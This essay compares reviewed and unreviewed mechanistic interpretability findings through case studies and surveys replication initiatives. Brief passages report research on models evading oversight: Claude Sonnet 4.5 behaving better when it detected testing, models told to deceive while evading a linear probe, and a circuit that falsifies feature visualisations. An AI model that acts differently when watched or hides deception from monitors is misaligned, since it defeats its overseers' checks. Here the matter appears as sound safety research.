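To answer this properly, someone would have to test a set of reviewed findings and a set of unreviewed ones and count the failures in each. The two sets would need to be about equally prominent, since well-known claims attract more tests. They would also need the same scrutiny afterwards, from equally capable people over the same number of years. The researchers would have to know how many claims each set contained at the start, including any that nobody mentioned again.

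Counting published failures can give a badly wrong answer if researchers test one group of claims more than the other. Suppose there are 100 reviewed claims and 100 unreviewed ones, and 20 in each group are false. If researchers test half of the reviewed claims but only a tenth of the unreviewed ones, they will find on average ten false reviewed claims and two false unreviewed ones. Those counts would make reviewed claims seem five times as likely to be false, although the two groups are equally reliable.

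Authors also choose where to publish. Google DeepMind's team uses the Alignment Forum for results that fall short of its standard for a paper, so its posts would probably be less reliable than its papers even if peer review had no effect. Most reviewed papers are public as preprints for months before acceptance, which makes reviewed and unreviewed work harder to separate.

The large studies of peer review don't compare how often reviewed and unreviewed findings fail. Bianchi and colleagues counted mistakes only in reviewed papers, Brierley and colleagues compared two versions of the same papers, and the NeurIPS experiments measured whether two committees agreed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way of checking the field's experiments, but it bases its case on one pair of conflicting papers and gives no failure rate. The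 remaining evidence comes from individual findings that became prominent enough for other people to test.

### Feature visualisation

Distill formally reviewed *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which explained how to generate an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a vision network. Ian Goodfellow handled the review, and the article links to three anonymous reports.

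The method starts with random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time:

new image = image + step size × (slope of the activation)

On its own, this usually produces a noisy pattern that activates the network but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still activate it after such changes.

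Looking for photographs that activate the neuron is simpler than optimising an image to do so. "Feature Visualization" argued against relying on photographs mainly because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs of dogs tend to contain eyes, snouts and fur together, so it is hard to tell from them which of these activates the neuron.

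They were more cautious about other points, noting that a single image might show only one of several things a neuron responds to. In one example, the first image suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, while a more varied set suggested fur texture. Photographs supported the second reading, including one of a spoon that looked a bit like fur. They also wrote that feature visualisation by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

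Almost three years passed before anyone measured how much these images of a network's middle layers help people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants synthetic images that strongly or weakly activate one part of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

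Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images helped. But when the researchers used photographs as the examples, accuracy rose to 92%, and correct answers came nearly four seconds faster. The experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 people gave the same result.

Borowski and colleagues also compared parts of the network that looked especially interpretable with parts chosen at random. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked parts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Cherry-picking may therefore have misled Distill's readers less than critics feared, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

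The causal argument got a more direct test in June 2021. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered one square of a photograph in two different places and asked people which copy would still activate the neuron strongly. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell. The results for crowdsourced participants were:

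| Examples that participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |

The synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. This is fairly strong evidence against the claimed advantage, at least for people trying to predict how a neuron responds to real pictures.

In June 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's visualisations can have nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They added a small circuit that makes one unit, A, behave like a feather detector on photographs and like a donut detector during visualisation. Let F be the activation of the real feather detector, D that of the donut detector, and k a very large number. E is a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The circuit then computes roughly:

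A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

The first term is zero for a photograph, so A equals F, and the second term is zero for a synthetic image, so A equals D. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A slightly different circuit could make a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested unmodified networks, which nobody thinks contain such a trap, and found that these networks process synthetic images and photographs of the same thing along largely different paths. They still called feature visualisation a useful tool.

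Roland Zimmermann, Robert Geirhos and Wieland Brendel worked on all three papers, so the correction depended heavily on one group's persistence. Olah also helped, and Borowski and colleagues thank him for answering questions on Distill's Slack.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a flaw in these tests. They reran the kind of task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about a feature. Participants should have scored 50%, the level of chance, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the feature was not.

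So the original 82% probably overstates how well people understood the neurons. The gap between synthetic images and photographs is harder to dismiss, because both groups did the same task. Colin and colleagues still show participants a synthetic image, alongside nine photographs and maps of where the feature is active. Feature visualisation is therefore still used as a supplement to real examples, which is close to how Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it when they checked their guesses.

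### Two accepted papers that disagreed

Lan and colleagues' example concerns small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network takes two reorderings, a and b, and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda released their explanation, *A Toy Model of Universality*, in February 2023, and ICML accepted it that year. They argued that the network represents each reordering by a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. It then scores each possible answer c:

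score = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, the three reorderings cancel and the score reaches its maximum. The trigonometric method that Nanda and Lieberum had found for modular addition is a special case. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda described their evidence for universality as mixed, because different networks used the same general method but learned different matrices.

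Ten months later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues offered another explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which ICML accepted in 2024. They argued that the network sorts reorderings into sets called cosets. For example, it might group them by where they send the fifth object. If one reordering moves that object to position 2, and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, the answer must be one of the 24 reorderings that send the fifth object to position 3. Combining several such clues leaves only one answer.

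Wilson Wu and colleagues released a paper in October 2024 that partly reconciled the two accounts. They found further structure in the networks and used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. This is a demanding test because an incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee. For the group of 120 reorderings, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

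According to Lan and colleagues, the first two papers were both partly right, but their methods differed too much to compare the results directly. Accepting both may have been reasonable, since each had real evidence and the disagreement led to a better account. But a reader in early 2024 couldn't have used peer review to decide between them. Even Wu and colleagues' explanation left more than half of the networks without a strong guarantee, and these are about the simplest networks anyone studies.

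### Induction heads

The unreviewed case comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread. On 8 March 2022, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that induction heads, which continue repeated text, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using what came earlier in the text. They measured it like this:

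score = (average error at token 500) − (average error at token 50)

A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra text.

Their evidence came from 34 models. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the design of small models so that induction heads could form earlier, the improvement came earlier too. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

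"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" openly describes the evidence for its main hypothesis as preliminary and indirect. It presents strong causal evidence for the smallest models, which consist only of attention layers, but mostly correlations for larger ones.

The first outside results were encouraging. In December 2022, Hritik Bansal and colleagues found that the induction heads in a 66-billion-parameter model overlapped with the heads that mattered most for learning tasks from examples. In July 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova disabled the small share of heads that behaved most like induction heads in two models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%.

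Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt published the main challenge in February 2025, almost three years after the original article. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as translating into French. When they disabled each kind in 12 models, they found that learning from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads do both jobs, so some of the effects that earlier researchers attributed to induction could have come from these heads' other role.

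This doesn't flatly contradict the 2022 article, because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues counted any improvement in prediction as a text goes on, including improvement from repeating a name in an earlier paragraph. Yin and Steinhardt measured how accurately a model performs a task after seeing a few examples. They also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so induction heads may help the model develop the more general mechanism.

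A preprint from November 2025 also casts some doubt on that idea. Kerem Sahin and colleagues trained a model without rewarding it for any token that an induction head could have predicted. The model copied much less than an ordinary model but did about as well on tasks whose answers didn't appear in the prompt.

Induction heads are still one of the best-established findings in the field. Researchers find them in many models and agree about what they do. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field on a Stanford website, credits their discovery with helping engineers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. But the broad hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models hasn't held up well, at least if in-context learning means learning new tasks from examples.

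### Sparse autoencoders, with and without review

Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes closest to a natural experiment. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released a preprint in September 2023, and ICLR accepted it a few months later. Trenton Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the Transformer Circuits Thread in early October 2023. Both teams trained SAEs on small language models and reported that the features were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

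The main criticisms since then apply to both:

- In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported in a forum post that SAEs make unusually harmful errors. He replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, then with random activations that were equally far from the originals. The reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions at least twice as much.
- In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had never learnt anything. Automated tests often rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.
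- Other researchers found "absorption", in which a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to fire on some examples of it because a more specific feature has taken them over.

Heap and colleagues' work on random networks showed that a high interpretability score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the network learnt. Even a random network gives each token its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "the" when the network has learnt nothing about it. The result doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks.

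Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in their original article, on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens but few of the richer kind they had found in the trained model. So the unreviewed article included a version of one of the most important later tests, though on a much smaller model. Anthropic's team had also written, before and after the article, that it wasn't sure SAEs found a network's "true features".

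By 2025 the practical results from SAEs were disappointing too, including in Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, adds an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had often noticed that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a steering vector from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

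Google DeepMind's team still thinks SAEs are good for finding things nobody was looking for, and gives the discovery of a model's hidden goal as an example. In 2026, Colin and colleagues used SAEs to extract features from all six vision models they studied.

The pair is a less useful test of peer review than it first appears. The later criticism was about a method both teams used, so it damaged both papers about equally. ICLR's reviewers either missed these problems or didn't consider them a reason to reject the paper. The preprint was also public before the Anthropic article, so its readers didn't have to wait for the conference.

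### The cases compared

| Finding | Main claim | Authors' hedges | Later tests | Delay | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (Distill, 2017; reviewed) | Synthetic images separate causes from correlations | Can show only one facet; never a complete explanation | 82% accuracy, against 92% with photographs; no clear advantage in predicting causes | 35 months | A useful supplement to photographs |
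| Group operations (ICML, 2023 and 2024; both reviewed) | The network multiplies matrices; or it uses cosets | Mixed evidence for universality (first paper) | A combined account guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of networks | 10 months to the rival account; 10 more to the combined one | Parts of both explanations |
| Induction heads (Thread, 2022; unreviewed) | They may drive most in-context learning in large models | Mostly correlations in large models | Other heads matter more for learning from examples, in 12 models | 9 months to a supportive test; 35 to the main challenge | The heads exist and copy patterns; their wider role is in dispute |
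| SAEs (Thread, 2023, unreviewed; ICLR, 2024, reviewed) | Features are easier to interpret than neurons | Small models; uncertain whether the features are the "true" ones | Harmful reconstruction errors; similar scores on random networks | 6 months to the first challenge; 15–16 to the random networks | A tool for discovery, weaker for well-defined tasks |

Each delay is the time from the first public version to the test in the table. Someone may well have raised the same objections earlier, in a conversation or a comment.

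The reviewed findings don't look clearly better or worse than the unreviewed ones. In each case, researchers had found something real and then described it too broadly or too simply. Their hedges were also a quite good guide to which claims would run into trouble. Olsson and colleagues said their evidence was weakest for large models, and the main challenge concerned those models. Feature visualisation is a partial exception, because its causal advantage was one of the article's more confident claims.

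### Does quick publication bring quick correction?

Supporters of fast release argue that an early version gets more scrutiny than a few reviewers could provide, so people find errors sooner. They can also point out that researchers use informal channels to publish failures, such as the ghost grads reversal and Google DeepMind's negative results, that might never have become papers.

The SAE case fits this argument best. Gurnee published his criticism as a forum post within six months, without waiting for a conference to accept it. By contrast, feature visualisation went almost three years before Borowski and colleagues tested it. But far fewer people worked on interpretability in 2017 than in 2023, and they had fewer tools. This could easily explain the difference even if the publishing channel had no effect.

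The claim about induction heads also went almost three years without a serious challenge, although the article was free to read and widely known. Claims about large models are expensive to test, and the early supportive results may have made the question seem less urgent. The group operations papers were peer reviewed but still challenged quickly. They were available as preprints, so critics could start work long before any conference proceedings appeared. Most of the benefit of speed seems to come from making work public early, which authors can do whether or not they submit it for review.

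A quick correction also has to reach the people who believed the original claim. Lan and colleagues observe that useful criticism is scattered among forum posts, social media, Discord servers and private messages, where it can get lost or deleted. By that standard, Borowski and colleagues' reviewed paper was a slow but effective correction, because later researchers cite it, reuse its design and have now found a flaw in that design.

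### Does reputation take the place of scrutiny?

The opposing argument is that, without review, readers who can't check a finding themselves may judge it by the fame of its authors or their laboratory. A weak claim from a famous team could then spread widely and attract money and students before anyone tests it, while a good criticism from an unknown researcher could go unread.

Some forum users think this has happened. The reader who complained about "genius worship" under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that one approach had dominated the field for years and that its disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable". This reader had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability and had left it out of an earlier list of research priorities.

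One reply called this a fair criticism of society in general, but suggested that having heroes can motivate people. Another defended paying more attention to some researchers, arguing that a few people contribute far more than most. That may be true, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether a particular claim by one of those people is correct.

A commenter on Lee Sharkey's June 2025 forum post *mech interp is not pre paradigmatic* found the failure of SAE-like methods unsurprising, and thought the long wait before anyone drew attention to it should have prompted a discussion about how the community does science. The commenter also asked why the community ignored most interpretability research by outsiders, where people had already written about the same problems.

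Sharkey partly addressed the point about outside research in a reply to someone else. He thought knowing more about computational neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

The record on SAEs only partly supports the commenter's complaint about delay. Gurnee raised a serious technical problem within six months, and Anthropic's own team kept publishing doubts. Tests of SAEs against simple alternatives on useful tasks came more slowly. Google DeepMind's team admits that it learnt little about its main question in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' scores on a measure of how accurately they reconstruct activations, without knowing how much accuracy it needed. The team blames the choice of measure and doesn't mention deference, but less famous supporters might have had to show sooner that the method was useful.

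Well-known researchers have raised similar concerns. Lan and colleagues cite a warning in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) that without extensive testing, studies leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation. The paper's many authors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The field appears open to criticism, since some of its leaders signed this warning.

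There is also a reasonable case for trusting an established team a bit more. Lan and colleagues think leading experts check their own work rigorously, while the wider community can't offer the same assurance. But outsiders usually can't see those internal checks, and the checks don't catch everything. Several people went over *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Anthropic's staff still published it with the faulty diagram.

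*Methodological disaster zone*, another Stanford page, offers a different defence in notes on a satirical song about two popular families of interpretability methods, one of which includes SAEs. Its author believes that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI, and doesn't accept that the field is in worse shape than the others. If that is right, critics may be finding more problems in interpretability partly because its researchers look for them and discuss them in public.

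Peer review doesn't remove the influence of reputation either. Olah was a founding editor of Distill when it published the article on feature visualisation, and the method became popular years before anyone showed that photographs work at least as well. Conference acceptance also gives a paper a reputation. Lan and colleagues write that both of the conflicting papers on group operations had passed review and appeared credible, so a reader might have stopped checking after the first one.

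### Why famous cases can't give an error rate

These cases do not show that all prominent findings need correcting, or that reviewed and unreviewed work fail equally often. People write about a finding's later history mainly when something interesting happened to it. Less dramatic cases include *Toy Models of Superposition*, which six individuals or groups replicated in part, and the forum posts on grokking and refusal, whose main findings survived conference review. Most posts and papers have no such history because nobody has tried to replicate them.

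The numbers are also very small. If feature visualisation and group operations were a random sample of reviewed findings, and both counted as needing correction, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewed findings that need correction would run from about 16% to 100%, which is almost uninformative. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

It is also unclear what should count as a failure. Feature visualisation's synthetic images help people predict what a neuron does, but they don't reveal causes better than photographs do, so whether the method failed depends on which claim is tested. Someone who picks the claim after seeing the results can make either publishing channel look better.

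In a useful study, researchers would randomly choose reviewed and unreviewed papers and posts from the same years and subjects, and write down one main claim from each before testing any. As far as possible, they would hide from the replicators where each claim had appeared. If 20% of claims from one group were false and 40% from the other, the study would need about 80 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two weeks per replication, the work would take one person about six years, although AI coding agents could probably shorten it considerably.

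## Can fast release be combined with outside review?

Researchers can already combine fast release with outside review by posting a full paper as a preprint before submitting it to a conference. Short notes, negative results and replications usually get no outside review. Several groups have tried to provide it, either by reviewing informal work before accepting it or by organising checks on results that are already public.

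| Arrangement | Who checks the work | When | Who bears the cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR Blogposts Track | Volunteer reviewers | Before acceptance, once a year | Reviewers | Yearly since 2022 |
| VISxAI workshop | Volunteer reviewers | Before acceptance, once a year | Reviewers; authors who travel | Yearly since 2018 |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshops | Volunteers from the field | Before acceptance, within weeks | Reviewers; authors who travel | ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 |
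| TMLR | Volunteer editors and reviewers | Before acceptance, all year round | Editors and reviewers | Well over a thousand papers since 2022 |
| Alignment Journal | Paid, named reviewers | Before acceptance | The journal | New in 2026 |
| Circuits Research Landscape | Five organisations | After release | The organisations | Once, in August 2025 |
| ARBOR | Anyone who joins a project | During the research | Participants | Open projects on reasoning models |
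| Second Look Research | Fellows in Chicago | After release | Its funders | One summer, 2026 |

### Reviewed outlets for informal work

The ICLR Blogposts Track reviews web pages, which often explain, test or criticise earlier research. Authors whose posts are accepted get a citable publication for work that few conferences would take as a paper, such as a failed replication. The track isn't especially quick, because it has one deadline a year and reviewing takes roughly two months. VISxAI is a similar outlet for interactive explanations.

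Workshops are quicker, and they usually leave authors free to submit a fuller version to a conference later. The mechanistic interpretability workshops use specialist reviewers, who are better placed than general conference reviewers to judge the methods. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of the Alignment Journal complain that workshops filter papers poorly, are expensive to attend and don't provide formal publications that help a researcher's career. The point about careers is fair, since a workshop paper counts for much less than a conference paper.

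TMLR, a free online journal, probably best suits the habit of posting preprints. It accepts submissions at any time and asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a paper doesn't have to look important. Sharkey and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* there in September 2025, eight months after releasing the preprint, which readers could use in the meantime. But Bianchi and colleagues found that mistakes still get through despite the emphasis on evidence.

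In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the Alignment Journal's founders propose to pay reviewers, credit them by name, have them write an abstract that summarises their assessment, and automate some of the work. According to *The Alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, a senior editor will usually recruit another researcher to handle each paper, while the senior board concentrates on policy, borderline cases and appeals.

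The reviewers' abstract is the most interesting of these ideas, because readers often see little more than a title and a summary. An abstract by the outside commenters at the top of Anthropic's article on Claude's "global workspace" would have been much harder to miss than their separate document. The journal is too new to know whether its payments will attract good reviewers or how quickly they will work.

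The Unjournal, a non-profit organisation, pays experts to evaluate research that is already online and publishes their evaluations. In its *Team Discussion* (April 2026), the organisation asks whether it should cover more technical AI safety work without duplicating the Alignment Journal. It also asks whether to go ahead with an evaluation of a blog post by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had estimated from published charts how efficiently one kind of AI training improves models. Ord's post was six months old by then and had been the subject of a themed week on another forum. Paid evaluation after release doesn't delay publication, but it can arrive after people have formed their opinions.

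### Organised checks after release

The Circuits Research Landscape, published in August 2025, is a more recent collective effort than Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples. In it, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, reported on their work with Anthropic's attribution graphs.

They applied the method to open-weight models and found some of the mechanisms that Anthropic had described in Claude. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an open model also represented "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". This showed that other teams could get the method to work on other models, although it was not an independent replication because Anthropic staff took part.

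ARBOR, a project from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, opens unfinished research to outsiders. According to Lan and colleagues, people post questions about the internals of reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results on a page for each experiment. Outsiders can therefore object while there is still time to change the experiment. But nobody has to read any particular page, so a project can still go unreviewed.

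### Second Look Research

Second Look Research is the most direct attempt to make replication a dedicated job. Its founder, Zephaniah Roe, says its fellows replicate "load-bearing AI safety papers", meaning papers that other work depends on. The first group of fellows worked in the summer of 2026 at XLab, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Chicago.

Roe set out the approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. Fellows write new code from the paper's description, check whether they get the same results, and then look for weaknesses such as a poor baseline or an effect that appears in only one model. If the original authors disagree with the findings, Second Look attaches their comments. Roe expected most replications to turn up at most two very minor problems. He warned that a team with a mandate to find papers that don't replicate would find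 some, whether or not the papers were wrong.

He had five criteria for choosing papers: how much a paper influences debate and policy, how much other research depends on it, how likely it seems to fail, how hard it is to replicate, and how recent it is. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget. But because the fellows favor papers that seem likely to fail, their results can't show how often AI safety papers fail in general.

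One of their first subjects was an article that Jack Lindsey published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. Lindsey had asked Claude to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. To measure whether the word was "in mind", he calculated a direction for it:

word's direction = (activations after "Tell me about [word]") − (average for the other words)

He then measured how closely Claude's activations lined up with that direction while it copied the sentence. They lined up more closely when he had told Claude to think about the word.

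*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a replication by Second Look, reported the same effect in all 14 open-weight models tested, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with model size. Because even the smallest models showed the effect, the replicators doubted its most exciting interpretation, that it involved metacognition (a model's awareness of its own thinking). They preferred a simpler explanation that Lindsey had already suggested, in which the instruction marks the coming words as worth attention.

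They also tested whether models could use this control to hide deception. They told two Qwen models to answer certain questions wrongly on purpose and to keep a linear probe from detecting it. The models still gave wrong answers, but none of the instructions lowered the probe's score.

Other people were checking the same article separately. In *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a student on a training course found the effect in one model, though it was weaker than in Claude. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no clear successes in a different experiment, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. All three reports appeared as separate posts on LessWrong rather than with Lindsey's article.

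### Is replication worth paying for?

Several commenters on Roe's plan doubted it was needed. One asked for an example of a paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. Roe mentioned a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training whose authors later admitted that parts of their original account were misleading. Another commenter thought that AI companies probably replicate useful findings internally. Roe doubted this and said outsiders couldn't learn from private replications anyway.

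A third commenter suggested that any finding attracts scrutiny once it becomes important enough. Roe replied that this is too late, because other researchers will have built on the finding by then. The claim about induction heads in large models supports his argument, since it took a long time to be challenged.

Roe rejected bounties for volunteers because computing alone can cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication. XLab's separate fellowship for original research gives a sense of the other costs. According to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*, each fellow gets a $10,000 stipend, housing and meals for ten weeks, and technical fellows get another $4,000 for computing. If a replication fellowship had similar terms and each fellow replicated two papers, each replication would cost at least $7,000. Repeating a finished replication on a new model should cost much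 less, and Second Look expects at most $5,000.

### Lan and colleagues' proposal

In a position paper that appeared at ACL in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose connecting scattered checks like the three on Lindsey's article. Their approach, continuous reviewing, would keep peer review as it is but also let people add criticism and new evidence to a piece of research at any time. The proposal has three parts.

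The central part is a website for "meta-results", which are useful findings that don't amount to a paper. Examples are comments, replications, negative results, small extensions and unfinished experiments. Each experiment would have a repository with its hypothesis, evidence and code. Others could comment on a single graph, copy the project and take it in a new direction, or finish work the original researcher had abandoned. The site would record who contributed what.

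One of their examples concerns the "indirect object identification" circuit, a well-known account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A researcher tested the circuit with a stricter method and reported in a LessWrong comment that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. The proposed site would display this as an open question that someone else could take up.

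The next part is a set of guidelines. Users would propose each guideline on its own page, such as "test the method on a network with random weights", and others would add evidence for or against it. The guidelines would stay open to revision, like Wikipedia articles. Lan and colleagues want them to be minimal and compare them with MIAME, a standard for what biologists must report about experiments that measure gene activity.

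An imaginary audit shows how a guideline might help. A hospital uses a language model to flag possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. When they patched activations from a run on a clear description of symptoms into a run on an altered description, the probability of "urgent" rose. The auditors reproduce this result but find that the researchers were wrong to use probability as the measure.

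Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the model gives scores of 0 to "urgent", 0 to "not urgent" and 2 to some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is then about 11%. If patching only lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, the probability rises to 33%, although the model is no better at telling urgent cases from others. The auditors should have looked at the difference between the first two scores:

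score("urgent") − score("not urgent")

This stays at 0 throughout. An audit that only reran the original code would have confirmed the misleading result.

The last part is a tool for tracing what a claim depends on. A citation usually points to a whole paper, but users of this tool would link a claim to the graph, experiment or assumption that supports it, then link that evidence to whatever supports it. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the tool would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. AI agents would do much of the tracing, and people would check their work.

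### Tracing one claim

Elhage and colleagues' suggestion in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition helps explain adversarial examples is a good test of this tool. If features overlap, an attacker can make many tiny changes to an input that add up to a large change in the wrong feature.

Two later papers took this up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes experiments on toy networks and on ResNet18, an image-recognition network. The other, by Stevinson and colleagues, appears to be the one ICML lists as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Second Look replicated that paper's toy experiments.

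Stevinson and colleagues' model first squeezes its input through a table of weights Wₑ and then compares the result with a vector w for each possible answer. The change to the input that best moves the model from the correct answer s to a wrong answer t is

δ = ε × Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) / (length of Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ))

where ε is the largest change allowed. If attacks work by exploiting the overlap between features, an ordinary attack algorithm should end up close to δ without being given the formula. It did. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the original paper reported 0.92 to 0.97, and Second Look got 1.00 after letting the algorithm run for longer.

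The replication also found a discrepancy. The paper describes an attack that starts from several random points, but the released code left this out. The table shows how often a five-dimensional model still gave the right answer under attack:

| Features per dimension | Original paper | Released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no superposition needed) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
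| 3 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

The main conclusion still holds, since the models with the most superposition are by far the easiest to fool in every column. But anyone relying on the second row would have thought that mild superposition did much less harm than it does under the stronger attack. Guidelines for auditors might therefore include checking that the released code runs the attack described in the paper.

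The claim that superposition causes adversarial examples in real image networks would then depend on a chain like this:

| The claim depends on | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks store features in superposition | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Six individuals or groups replicated parts of it |
| Attacks on small networks exploit the overlap | Stevinson and colleagues | Second Look replicated it |
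| Less superposition makes small networks harder to fool | Stevinson and colleagues; *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* | Second Look replicated the first, with different numbers |
| Real image networks are vulnerable for the same reason | The ResNet18 experiments | Not part of Second Look's replication |

Lan and colleagues suggest scoring such chains with probabilistic soft logic, a method that gives each statement a value between 0 and 1. If a claim needs both A and B to be true, the standard rule is

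support = max(0, A + B − 1)

Suppose users give 0.9 to the evidence from small networks (A) and 0.4 to the step from small networks to real ones (B). The claim then gets 0.3. Another perfect replication on small networks could raise the claim's score only to 0.4, while evidence that lifted B to 0.8 would raise it to 0.7. Users can easily see from these scores that the next replication should test B, which is hard to see from a list of citations.

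The scores deserve less trust, because people or AI agents have to supply the starting values. They could easily become the kind of precise but poorly grounded measure that Olah and Jermyn warned about. Lan and colleagues agree that the scores should only be suggestions. A score can also hide a rival explanation. Ilyas and colleagues' evidence that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data is missing from this chain, so someone would have to think to add it.

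### Who would do the work?

Lan and colleagues recognise that checking other people's results brings little prestige and takes time away from writing papers. They propose that reviewers build public portfolios, as programmers do on GitHub, and get credit for negative results or small corrections. They point to the discussion on LessWrong as evidence that people will take part.

This is the weakest part of the proposal. A portfolio helps a researcher's career only if employers value it, a condition Lan and colleagues mention only in passing. Comments are rare on alphaXiv, and Distill's volunteers burned out. Recognition may be enough to attract short comments, but a replication that takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars probably requires salaried staff, as at Second Look.

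AI coding agents should reduce the work. But Second Look found that writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering, and a person still has to decide what a discrepancy means.

### Who would moderate it?

Lan and colleagues propose letting readers see all contributions to a discussion, only those from verified people, or only those from verified experts in the relevant field. Users could also hide comments with many downvotes or keep their own map of what a claim depends on. Verified contributors could stay anonymous to the public. An AI system might check whether a voter had given a logical reason before counting the vote.

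Offering several views is better than letting one group of moderators decide what everybody reads. But the site would choose its experts by reputation and references, much as conferences choose reviewers, so well-known researchers would keep much of their influence. Someone would also have to design the voting system and settle disputes over who counts as an expert. Lan and colleagues list governance among their unsolved problems.

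### Could a checklist give false assurance?

The danger is greater than usual because Lan and colleagues want regulators and companies to use the guidelines in areas such as medicine and finance. A hospital manager who can't judge an interpretability study might treat a completed checklist as proof of safety.

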